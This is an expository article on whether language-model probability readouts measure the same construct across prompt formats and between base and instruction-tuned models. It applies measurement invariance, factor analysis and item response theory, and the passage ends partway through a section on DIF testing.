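# Does a language model's probability readout measure the same construct across prompt formats?

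## What a probability readout is, and how the prompt format enters it

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most people use a model to generate text, which software does by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Researchers often skip this step and use the probabilities directly. A probability readout is a score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to chosen tokens or strings. Researchers use readouts to grade models on multiple-choice exams, test their grammar, estimate how confident a model is in an answer, and have one model rate the output of another.

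Every readout needs a prompt, and every prompt has a format, which consists of its wording, option labels, layout, spacing and any chat markup. Researchers often compare readouts from prompts with different formats. The most common such comparison is between a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and an instruction-tuned model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model built on that base, replies with two sentences that name Bush and give his dates in office. Both outputs open with the same name, so a researcher could compare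 the probability of "George" at the start of each. Suppose the base model gives 0.6 and the tuned model 0.9 (invented numbers). The tuned model may be more certain of the fact, but the difference could also arise because the base model was finishing a sentence and the tuned model was starting a reply. A tuned model that usually began its replies with "In 2006, the president was" would give "George" a probability near zero at the start of a reply and be just as correct.

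The researcher wants to measure knowledge of who was president. In the theory of testing, an unobserved property like this that a score should reflect is called a construct. The two numbers are comparable only if each relates to that knowledge in the same way, a condition known as measurement invariance.

### From one token to a string

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) describes P(token | context), the probability of a token given all the text before it, as the fundamental unit of a language model's computation. Every readout builds on this probability. Since these probabilities are often tiny, researchers usually work with their logarithms. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.001 has −6.91. Some researchers use surprisal, which is the log-probability with its sign flipped.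 *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) measures the surprisal of each point on a rating scale and takes the point with the lowest surprisal as the model's rating, without generating any text.

The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in the context. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a prompt x and a string y of ℓ tokens, the total score is

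$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

and the length-normalised score divides this sum by ℓ. The division matters because every extra token lowers the total. Take a two-token string with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and a four-token string with 0.5 at every step. The totals are −2.30 and −2.77, which favours the short string. The averages are −1.15 and −0.69, which favours the long one.

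The choice between total and average scores can change accuracy greatly. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) scored the largest GPT-3 model both ways on the same items. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy was 57.6% by total score and 77.2% by average. On the easy part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the total score did better, with 73.5% accuracy compared with 67.0% for the average.

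### Readouts over a short list of answers

Many readouts avoid long strings by giving the model a few short answers to choose from. In the option-letter format, the prompt lists the choices under labels such as A, B and C and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the labels. The score for option k is usually its share of the probability on all the labels in the list L:

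$$p_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{m \in L} P(m \mid x)}$$

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses the correct option's share of the probability as a fractional mark between 0 and 1, which keeps information that right-or-wrong marking would lose.

A Yes/No readout is the same calculation with two answers, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Researchers also report it as log-odds, log P(Yes) − log P(No), which carries the same information on an unbounded scale. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the token variants that count as each answer before taking the logarithms.

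P(True) applies this method to a model's own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer to a question, then showed the model a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the True option. Despite the name, this format scores the option labels, not the word "true", so scoring the word itself is a slightly different measurement.

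### What happens to a base model on the way to a chat

Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on conversations. The objective is still to predict the next token, but as Lambert explains, developers usually leave the user's words out of the loss, so the model learns to predict responses and not questions. Tuning makes the model far more likely to follow a question with an answer in the trained style than with more web page text.

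Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. The reward model scores whole responses, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise those scores. A token's probability in a base model estimates how likely that token is to come next in a text. After RLHF, it also reflects which responses earned reward. Kadavath and colleagues remark that such training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the best-rewarded behaviour, which matters for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

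A chat template is code that converts a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. It labels each message with its role (system, user or assistant), wraps the message in special tokens, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A readout taken right after that marker is the probability of the first token of a reply. Model families use different markers, so two readouts from "the chat format" may come from different formats. A base model normally has no template and just continues the text it is given.

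### Answer mass

Rescaling over the permitted answers discards a number that often matters. Consider a Yes/No question in two formats, with invented probabilities:

| | Yes | No | All other tokens | Rescaled Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Format 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The two formats give the same rescaled scores and the same log-odds (log 3, about 1.10). But the total probability on the permitted answers, called the answer mass, is 0.04 in the first format and 0.80 in the second. When the answer mass is low, the rescaled score describes only a small part of the model's distribution, and the model would usually write something other than a permitted answer.

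Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, shows that the answer mass can be close to zero. The study computes the probability that a model, asked for a random number between 1 and N, replies with each whole number in the range and then stops. Qwen3-0.6B in its default chat template reasons before it answers. The probability that it opens with the token that starts a reasoning block is 0.99965, and the answer mass at that position is around 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling such small probabilities still gives a distribution that looks like any other. Ansari switched the reasoning off for the study, discarded every distribution with an answer mass below 0.0001, and required at least 0.10 for the main comparisons. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 written replies from the same model with reasoning off. The computed answer mass was 0.150, and 14.4% of the replies were valid numbers.

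A high answer mass does not guarantee a good readout, however. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, separated the effects of the question and the list of choices on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Showing models the choices without the question raised the answer mass from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, near the 25% expected from random guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points and the mass by only 3. The list mostly moved probability onto the eligible strings, and the question shifted it among them. Across prompts, answer mass correlated positively with accuracy for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 (a rank correlation of 1.00 on MMLU) and negatively for curie, a base GPT-3 model (−0.84). Answer mass is therefore worth reporting alongside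 a readout, but it does not establish that the readout is valid.

### Surface form competition

Some of the missing probability may be on correct answers that are worded differently. Holtzman and colleagues introduced the term "surface form competition" for this. Their example asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with "Whirlpool bath" as the only sensible option and "Puddle" among the others. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is correct but not listed. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little, so a wrong option in more common words can outscore it. Trivial differences in form also split probability. In many tokenisers, "17" with a space before it and "17" without one are separate tokens, so Ansari adds their probabilities together.

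Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that the probability lost to synonyms cannot exceed 1 minus the answer mass. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, counting synonyms toward the answers they express could not change the winner. In the table above, Format 2 meets this condition because its remainder is 0.20 and its gap is 0.40, so "Yes" wins even if every other token means "no". Format 1 has a remainder of 0.96 and a gap of only 0.02, so most of the probability could be on other words for "no" despite the readout of 0.75.

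There are two common remedies. One is to list the options in the prompt under single-token labels, which Kadavath and colleagues consider crucial because otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability of one answer. Holtzman and colleagues proposed the other, which is to divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral cue, so that rare phrases are not penalized for being rare. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction generally lowers accuracy for models that do well when the prompt lists the choices, especially the strongest instruction-tuned ones. So the scoring rule that suits a base model may put its tuned counterpart at a disadvantage, and applying one rule to both does not by itself make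 the comparison fair.

### Three changes that "format" can hide

In the president example, the two readings of "George" differ in the context, the tokens that the researcher scores, and the weights.

The context can change while the model and the scored tokens stay the same. Hu and Levy compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet" with their probabilities after a prompt that quotes this fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that performed the second task perfectly would give identical distributions in both contexts, but its training does not ensure this.

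Adding a chat template also changes the context strongly. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) asked three small instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to name the right tool from a list of ten, or "None", with and without the template. For Qwen3-4B in English, the share of first tokens that began a candidate name fell from 73.0% without the template to 17.5% with it, and it fell in all six combinations of model and language. With the template, the models tended to restate the cue ("tool:") before answering, which made the first token a worse place to look for the answer, even though the share of outputs with no readable answer dropped from 9.2% to 0.5%.

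Changing the prompt format can change which tokens are scored, which is easy to overlook because the question stays the same. Hu and Levy test whether a model favours "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied" by scoring the two sentences themselves, the words "Yes" and "No" after a question about one sentence, or the digits 1 and 2 after a question about both. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise score the word "warmth" in one quiz format and the letter D in another. Even the same word, such as "George", may be one token with a leading space in the middle of a sentence and a different token without the space at the start of a turn.

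Most comparisons of base and tuned models aim to study the effect of different weights, which is hard to isolate. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on grade-school maths problems the base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its probability over a range of first tokens, while the instruction-tuned version puts nearly all of it on one. Ansari takes more care than most to isolate the effect of training, by filling in "Answer: " at the start of the tuned model's turn. Comparing plain text for the base model with an open chat turn for the tuned one would mix that effect with the effect of forcing a number into the scored position. In all 15 pairs of models, the tuned model gave a less uniform spread of numbers than the base model. However, the base models' prompts had two worked examples and no template, while the tuned models' prompts had a template and no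 examples, so some of the difference could come from context.

A cleaner design would run both sets of weights on the same token sequence, and also run one set with and without the template. But at least one model would then be receiving input in a format its developers did not intend, as Lee concedes about running chat models on raw text.

### Which models allow a readout

All of this requires access to the probabilities, which is unavailable for many leading models. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI cut the number of top tokens it reports from 20 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Google withdrew log-probabilities from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. A short list of top tokens is a poor substitute for the full distribution because it may omit every variant of an answer, as *Surrogate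 Fidelity* notes. Even fewer models let users score an answer of their own choosing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model that has allowed this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

Log-probabilities are also harder to get from reasoning models. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Even with full access, as Takayama and Shimizu note, a model that reasons before it answers has no direct next-token probability for the answer at the end of the prompt. The probability right after the reasoning is available, but it depends on the reasoning text the model happened to produce. Most of the evidence on format effects therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and largely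 from models that answer without reasoning first.

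## What it takes for two formats to measure the same thing

To measure a construct such as knowledge of American presidents, a researcher can ask a model several questions and treat each score as an imperfect sign of it. The usual way to write this down is the factor model. For item i,

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here x is the score on the item, such as the log-odds of the correct answer, and ξ is the amount of the construct. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score when ξ is zero, so easier questions have higher intercepts. The error ε covers everything else that affects the score, and has mean zero and variance θ.

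In an invented example, a question has a loading of 0.5 and, in plain text, an intercept of 1. A model with ξ = 2 then has expected log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. If a chat format lowers the intercept to 0, the same model with the same knowledge has expected log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73. Someone who sees only the two probabilities might wrongly conclude that the model knows less in chat, a mistake that Hirschfeld and von Brachel warn about.

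Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave measurement invariance the formal definition that most later work uses. A score is invariant across groups v if

$$F(x \mid \xi, v) = F(x \mid \xi)$$

where F is the distribution of scores. Among respondents with the same amount of the construct, scores have the same distribution in every group. Put another way, once ξ is known, the group adds no information about the score. The groups themselves may still score very differently. A tuned model may know more than its base, and an invariant readout would then be higher for the tuned model, as it should be.

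### The levels of invariance

Whole distributions are hard to check, so researchers usually test whether the parameters of the factor model are equal across groups. If the construct has mean κ and variance φ in a group, the model implies

$$E(x_i) = \tau_i + \lambda_i \kappa, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j \varphi$$

Loadings therefore show up in how the items vary together, while intercepts affect only the averages. Researchers test the loadings first and then the intercepts. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the levels and the comparisons that each one permits:

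| Level | What is equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | None |
| Metric | The above and the loadings λ | Covariances and unstandardised regression slopes |
| Scalar | The above and the intercepts τ | The same, plus means of the construct |
| Strict | The above and the error variances θ | The same as scalar |

Metric invariance across two formats would let a researcher compare how steeply knowledge rises with model size in each. Comparing average knowledge between the formats would require scalar invariance.

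Each level is a special case of the one before it, so a stricter model can never fit better, and researchers check how much worse it fits. With six items, two groups and one construct, equal loadings add five constraints, equal intercepts add five more, and equal error variances add six. If a set of constraints is true, the chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, should rise by about one for each constraint. In large samples the chi-square test rejects models over trivial differences, so many researchers instead use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model improves on one that treats the items as unrelated. A common rule accepts the stricter model if CFI drops by no more than about 0.01. The choice of criterion may affect the verdict. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that psychology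 studies that report indices like CFI also tend to report higher levels of invariance.

Meredith's own data, the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests, show a failure at the scalar level. Meredith explained the scores with three underlying abilities. A model that allowed some tests to have sex differences beyond those due to the abilities fitted well (a chi-square of 143.3 on 129 degrees of freedom). Requiring the abilities to account for every sex difference added eight constraints and worsened the fit, raising chi-square by 47.8. One of the tests with its own sex difference was general information, on which the men's extra education almost certainly helped them. Averaging the 12 tests would have mixed the effect of that education into the comparison of abilities.

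Full invariance is rare in survey data. Researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which some items keep equal loadings and intercepts and the rest may differ. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance reported for about a third of tests. A common minimum is two invariant items per construct, though Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations with conflicting results on whether two are enough. A newer approach, approximate invariance, allows every parameter to differ a little by giving the differences a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. This would suit a format that shifts every question slightly. It works badly when a few questions shift a lot, because the prior pulls their estimates toward the average and distorts the estimates for the other questions too.

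Researchers also disagree about strict invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip it because comparing construct means does not depend on it, whereas Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as necessary for comparing constructs at all. Meredith argues that error variances matter for selection, because if scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified people have different chances of passing a cutoff. The same would be true of a probability readout. Suppose a filter keeps answers whose log-odds exceed a threshold, and the expected score is the same in both formats, 1 below the threshold. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in one format and 2 in the other, the filter keeps 16% of answers in the first format and 31% in the second.

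These steps mean little if the configural model is wrong. Hayduk argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) that researchers habitually fail to test that model properly. Many do not test invariance at all. Vandenberg and Lance, in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (2000), called invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups and observed that organisational researchers rarely tested it.

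### Respondents, items and groups when models take the test

In human testing, people are the respondents, questions are the items, and countries or sexes are the groups. With language models, what fills each of these roles depends on what the researcher wants to compare.

When researchers compare models on a benchmark, each model is a respondent and each question is an item. Estimating loadings therefore requires many models, because repeated runs of one model do not add respondents. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times each. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on 240 of the items, weighting the repeated runs so that each model counted once, which left an effective sample of 25. It is also unclear what population such a sample would represent, which the next section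 discusses.

Other studies compare facts or sentences within one model, for instance by the model's confidence in each fact or its acceptability score for each sentence. When facts are compared, each fact is treated as a respondent, and several prompts about it serve as the items. A researcher could ask about 200 facts in four wordings each, once in plain text and once in chat, and fit a factor model to the results.

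Evidence that a format preserves comparisons between models does not show that it preserves comparisons between facts within a model, or vice versa. If a format lowers the log-odds on the same five questions by the same amount in every model, the ranking of models by average log-odds stays the same. But a study of which facts a model knows best would underestimate the model's certainty about those five.

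Testing the same weights in two formats is a repeated measurement, like testing the same people twice. Invariance matters here too. Wu and colleagues include "the same respondents across time" among the groups their advice covers, and Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, include experimental conditions. Language models suit this design better than people because a model with fixed weights does not get tired or remember the previous session. If the construct is something stored in the weights, such as a fact, it is the same in both formats, so any systematic difference between the readouts must come from the format.

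That inference fails for constructs that a prompt can change. A prompt that asks a model to play a conservative judge may change the values the model expresses, in which case the second format has altered what the researcher wanted to measure. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe a related disagreement over the unit of measurement. Some studies treat a model as one individual, others treat its answer probabilities as a population of opinions, and others create many "personas" by prompting. They argue that researchers should justify this choice explicitly, because a measuring instrument needs a defined population.

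A base model and its tuned version share most of what they learned, but tuning can change both what a model knows and how it expresses it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Further training on law would raise a model's average score, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models fine-tuned on different data.

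### A worked example in log-odds

In a hypothetical example, a model gives the correct answers to three questions probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 in format A, which are log-odds of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. The table shows three possible sets of results from a second format, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.90 (2.20) |
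| All log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | 0.73 (1.01) | 0.97 (3.47) | 0.996 (5.49) |
| Then 1 subtracted from every item | 0.50 (0.01) | 0.92 (2.47) | 0.99 (4.49) |
| Or instead, 3 subtracted from item 3 only | 0.73 (1.01) | 0.97 (3.47) | 0.92 (2.49) |

Multiplying by 2.5 is a change of unit. The order of the items survives, and every gap between log-odds grows by the same factor. The average probability also rises from 0.77 to 0.90, which could easily pass for an increase in knowledge. Dividing the new log-odds by 2.5 recovers the old ones exactly. (Temperature correction, a standard repair for overconfident models, works on this principle.)

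Subtracting 1 from every item keeps their order and the gaps between them, but lowers each one relative to a fixed threshold, so item 1 drops to even odds. Adding 1 back to every item reverses the shift.

Subtracting 3 from item 3's log-odds puts it below item 2, so no single multiplication and addition applied to all three items can restore the original values. Item 3's probability drops only from 0.996 to 0.92 because probabilities are compressed near 1. The same subtraction would lower item 1's probability from 0.73 to 0.12.

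A change of format can shift every question equally under one scoring method and unequally under another. Suppose a format adds 1 to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. If the model previously gave the correct answer a probability of 0.80, that probability rises to 0.92 where the correct answer is "Yes" and falls to 0.60 where it is "No". Scoring the probability of the correct answer can therefore make a general preference for "Yes" look like a problem with particular questions. Scoring the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" before marking the answers would show the same shift on every question.

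Fit tests do not detect all of these changes. A factor has no natural unit, so if every loading is multiplied by 2.5, a model with equal loadings across formats and a more spread-out construct fits the covariances just as well. A change of unit therefore passes the metric test, but it usually fails the scalar test because it also widens the gaps between easy and hard questions. A uniform shift can pass the scalar test too. If all items have the same loading, subtracting 1 from every item is mathematically the same as lowering the construct's mean, so the shift appears as a loss of knowledge. The scalar test is good at finding shifts in specific items, provided that enough other items do not shift.

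Measuring the same weights in both formats helps with this gap. If the construct is knowledge stored in the weights, a lower score in chat than in plain text cannot reflect a real loss of knowledge. This argument doesn't apply to comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, because tuning changes the weights. In those comparisons, the factor model alone cannot separate a common bias from a real change.

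### Method variance

Meredith suspected that biased items usually reflect some additional unobserved variable that is irrelevant to the purpose of the test. A prompt format can introduce one, such as a liking for the letter A or a habit of opening with "Sure". Since that tendency affects every item in the format, it makes the items agree with each other for the wrong reason. Psychologists call the resulting variation method variance. For item i in format f, the factor model gains a term:

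$$x_{if} = \tau_{if} + \lambda_{if}\,\xi + \gamma_{if}\,m_f + \varepsilon_{if}$$

where m is the tendency specific to the format and γ is its effect on the item. Suppose the construct accounts for 30% of the variance in each item, the format for 40% and error for the rest, and that the tendencies in different formats are unrelated. Two items in the same format then correlate at 0.7, and two items in different formats at 0.3. A researcher who used only one format would see the 0.7 and think the test was excellent.

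Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to expose this in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates everything with everything. Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits do, even when those different traits share a method. Here is what this might look like across a set of models, with knowledge of history and skill at arithmetic as the traits and option-letter and full-string readouts as the methods (invented correlations):

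| Pair of scores | Traits dominate | Format dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different formats | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Different traits, same format | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, different formats | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, a model's history score by option letter correlates more strongly with its arithmetic score by option letter than with its history score by the other format. Without a second trait for comparison, a paper might present the correlation of 0.35 between formats as moderate agreement and miss this problem.

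Contreras's questionnaire fails even the first requirement. It covered 12 tendencies of chat models, such as excessive refusal and unrequested elaboration, in two item formats: direct statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5, and short scenarios with four options. The two formats gave unrelated rankings of the 25 models, with an average correlation of −0.067 for the same tendency. Yet the scales built from the direct statements had internal consistencies of at least 0.93, which most test developers would consider excellent. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark called STONIC, where a values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations had a median rank correlation of 0.04 within the same model. These studies show that consistency within one format is no evidence of agreement with another. They scored answers about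 behaviour and values, however, so they do not show that probability readouts of factual knowledge are as sensitive to format.

Noisy scores cannot correlate highly even when they measure the same thing, so a low correlation between formats does not prove that they measure different things. Contreras checked for this problem when comparing the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their behaviour. Given the reliability of the ratings, the highest possible correlation was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The average observed correlation was 0.09, so noise in the ratings was not the main reason it was low.

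A high correlation is easier to over-interpret. Correlation doesn't depend on a scale's unit or origin, so the first three rows of the log-odds table correlate perfectly even though item 1 moves from 0.60 to 0.73 to 0.50. Correlation can also stay high when a few items change a lot. If the log-odds of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 2, and a new format subtracts 3 from five of them chosen at random, the two sets of log-odds still correlate at about 0.95. The probability for one of those five questions may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.31.

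Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had models answer the same survey items in Lithuanian and in English. The answers correlated at 0.889 per item but shifted by 0.26 points on average on the rating scale. Didenko and colleagues compared 20 models on cultural values, varying the topic and the role the model had to play. Eleven of the models also answered in a second language and at a second sampling temperature. The rankings of models agreed better than chance under every variation, while scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Better-than-chance agreement is a weak standard, since individual models can still swap places. Results like these can support a claim that one model scores above another in both conditions, but they don't justify subtracting a score in one condition from a score in the other, which scalar invariance would permit.

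### Whether invariance is the right standard for models

Sühr and colleagues regard invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and they extend this concern to comparisons between models. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) says that invariance is unnecessary for describing a single model but may be necessary when a study compares models, versions or "systematically varied prompt populations" and interprets differences in scores as differences in the construct. A comparison between a set of plain-text prompts and a set of chat prompts is a comparison of prompt populations. For comparing average scores between humans and models, Lin requires at least scalar invariance or, for rating scales, its equivalent, in which the points at which respondents move from one answer category to the next must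 match.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject this approach. They have models play people with particular biographies to test whether more detailed biographies produce more realistic personalities. They call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to treat factor-analytic fit or invariance as a sign of a model's capability. Their main reason is that human populations often fail the same tests when researchers compare countries, so a simulation would have to match its human targets more closely than human populations match each other. They also want a measure that can show gradual improvement while simulations are still poor, which a test that every current model fails cannot do.

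This is a reasonable objection to using invariance to grade models, but a weaker one to using it to decide whether two scores are comparable. Subtracting a base model's readout from a tuned model's assumes a common scale, whether or not the models simulate people well.

Researchers who compare human cultures have a similar dispute, which Didenko and colleagues summarise. Christian Welzel and others argue that strict invariance is too demanding a requirement and that its absence does less harm than critics suppose. Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. The dispute matters to Didenko and colleagues because their benchmark draws on Welzel's index of emancipative values, which lacks invariance across human cultures according to an analysis by Boris Sokolov. They therefore limit their claims to the rank order of models.

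Comparing only ranks is a sensible fallback, and Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully. In image classification, for example, rankings held up on recreated test sets even though the accuracy figures changed. But they add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which excludes most comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. Ranks are also too weak for many claims researchers want to make. The claim "the tuned model is 0.2 more confident" requires a common unit and a common origin, even if invariance tests are too strict.

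The objection that factor analysis is too sensitive also matters less when the same model answers in both formats, because the researcher can change one feature of the prompt at a time and measure how each item's log-odds change. Sühr and colleagues count such direct intervention among the advantages of studying models, since a person who took the same exam again with only the spacing changed would remember the first attempt.

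### Human questionnaires given to models

Most formal evidence about invariance in language models comes from comparisons between models and people rather than across prompt formats. In 2023 Florian Dorner and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires designed for humans. According to Contreras, theirs is one of the studies in which models agreed with statements regardless of content and did not reproduce the five personality dimensions that the questionnaires measure in people.

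Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues found the same thing in a later, larger study of 56 instruction-tuned models and 29 questionnaires. Many questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". In humans, average answers to the two kinds of item correlated between −0.69 and −0.82. In models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in the humans'. The models' internal consistency was high (0.85 to 0.96) on questionnaires without reversed items but fell to zero or below on balanced ones. Most of the apparent consistency came from agreeing with everything, which is an extreme form of method variance.

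Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether models could stand in for survey respondents. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the answers with those of the 263 people in the original survey. The models usually reproduced the direction of relationships between attitudes, engagement and performance. But each simulated respondent's answers varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for humans. For 10 of the 37 models, the factor structure of a work-engagement scale matched the human one no better than if the items had been shuffled.

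These failures are good evidence against reading a model's questionnaire score as if it were a person's. They are much weaker evidence about whether two prompt formats are comparable, because the studies changed the respondent rather than the prompt. A model could lack any human-like trait of extraversion and still give the same log-odds in plain text and in chat. The two readouts would then share a scale, whatever they measure. Alternatively, both formats could reproduce the human factor structure while one of them shifts every answer upward by half a point. Only a study that gives the same items to the same models in both formats can distinguish these cases.

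## Finding format effects item by item

A change of format can have little effect on most questions but a large effect on a few. The usual tool for finding those few is item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict the response to each item from the respondent's ability and the item's properties. Testing organisations use it to check whether an exam question is harder for one group of candidates than for equally able candidates in another. The same methods could show which questions a chat template makes harder for a language model.

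### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, a respondent with ability θ answers item i correctly with probability

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty b is the ability at which this probability is 0.5, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), so this is the factor model again, with a as the loading and −ab as the intercept. A one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination, and a three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses.

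An item has differential item functioning (DIF) between two formats if equally able respondents have different expected scores on it. When only the difficulty changes, psychometricians call the DIF uniform. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1, and its difficulty is 0 in plain text and 1 in chat. The expected score drops from 0.50 to 0.27 for a model with ability 0 and from 0.88 to 0.73 for a model with ability 2, a loss of 1 unit of log-odds in both cases.

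DIF is non-uniform when the discrimination changes. If the difficulty stays at 0 and the discrimination doubles from 1 to 2, a model with ability −1 drops from 0.27 to 0.12, and a model with ability 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The average over the two models stays at 0.50, so comparing average scores would miss the change.

A DIF test finds items that shift more or less than the rest. Like the scalar test, it can miss a shift that all items share, because such a shift looks the same as a change in ability.

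### Testing one item

Researchers can test for DIF without fitting an IRT model. The Mantel–Haenszel test, devised for medical studies in 1959, sorts respondents into strata of similar ability and compares the groups within each stratum. In this invented example, 100 models answer a question in plain text and another 100 answer it in chat. Half of each set falls in a low stratum and half in a high one, based on their scores on the rest of the benchmark.

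| Stratum | Format | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Plain | 20 | 30 |
| Low | Chat | 10 | 40 |
| High | Plain | 40 | 10 |
| High | Chat | 30 | 20 |

In the low stratum, the odds of a right answer are 20/30 in plain text and 10/40 in chat, a ratio of 2.67. The ratio in the high stratum is also 2.67. To combine strata, let A and B be the numbers right and wrong in plain text, C and D the numbers right and wrong in chat, and N the total in the stratum. The common odds ratio is

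$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{8 + 8}{3 + 3} = 2.67$$

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts this ratio to a "delta" scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Here delta is about −2.3, and the negative sign means that the item is harder in chat. ETS counts an effect as large if delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. This item meets the second condition only narrowly, because the standard error is 0.76. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 5.0. With half as many models in every cell, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from 1.1 to 6.5 and the item would no longer count as large.

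Stratifying by ability keeps differences in ability between the two sets of models from being mistaken for a format effect. Suppose that format has no effect, and that 30% of weak models and 70% of strong ones answer correctly in either format. If the plain-text set contained 80 strong models and 20 weak ones, and the chat set the reverse, there would be 62 right answers in plain text and 38 in chat. The raw odds ratio would be 2.66, nearly the same as in the table, even though the ratio within each stratum would be 1.

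Logistic regression can test for both kinds of DIF at once:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 s g$$

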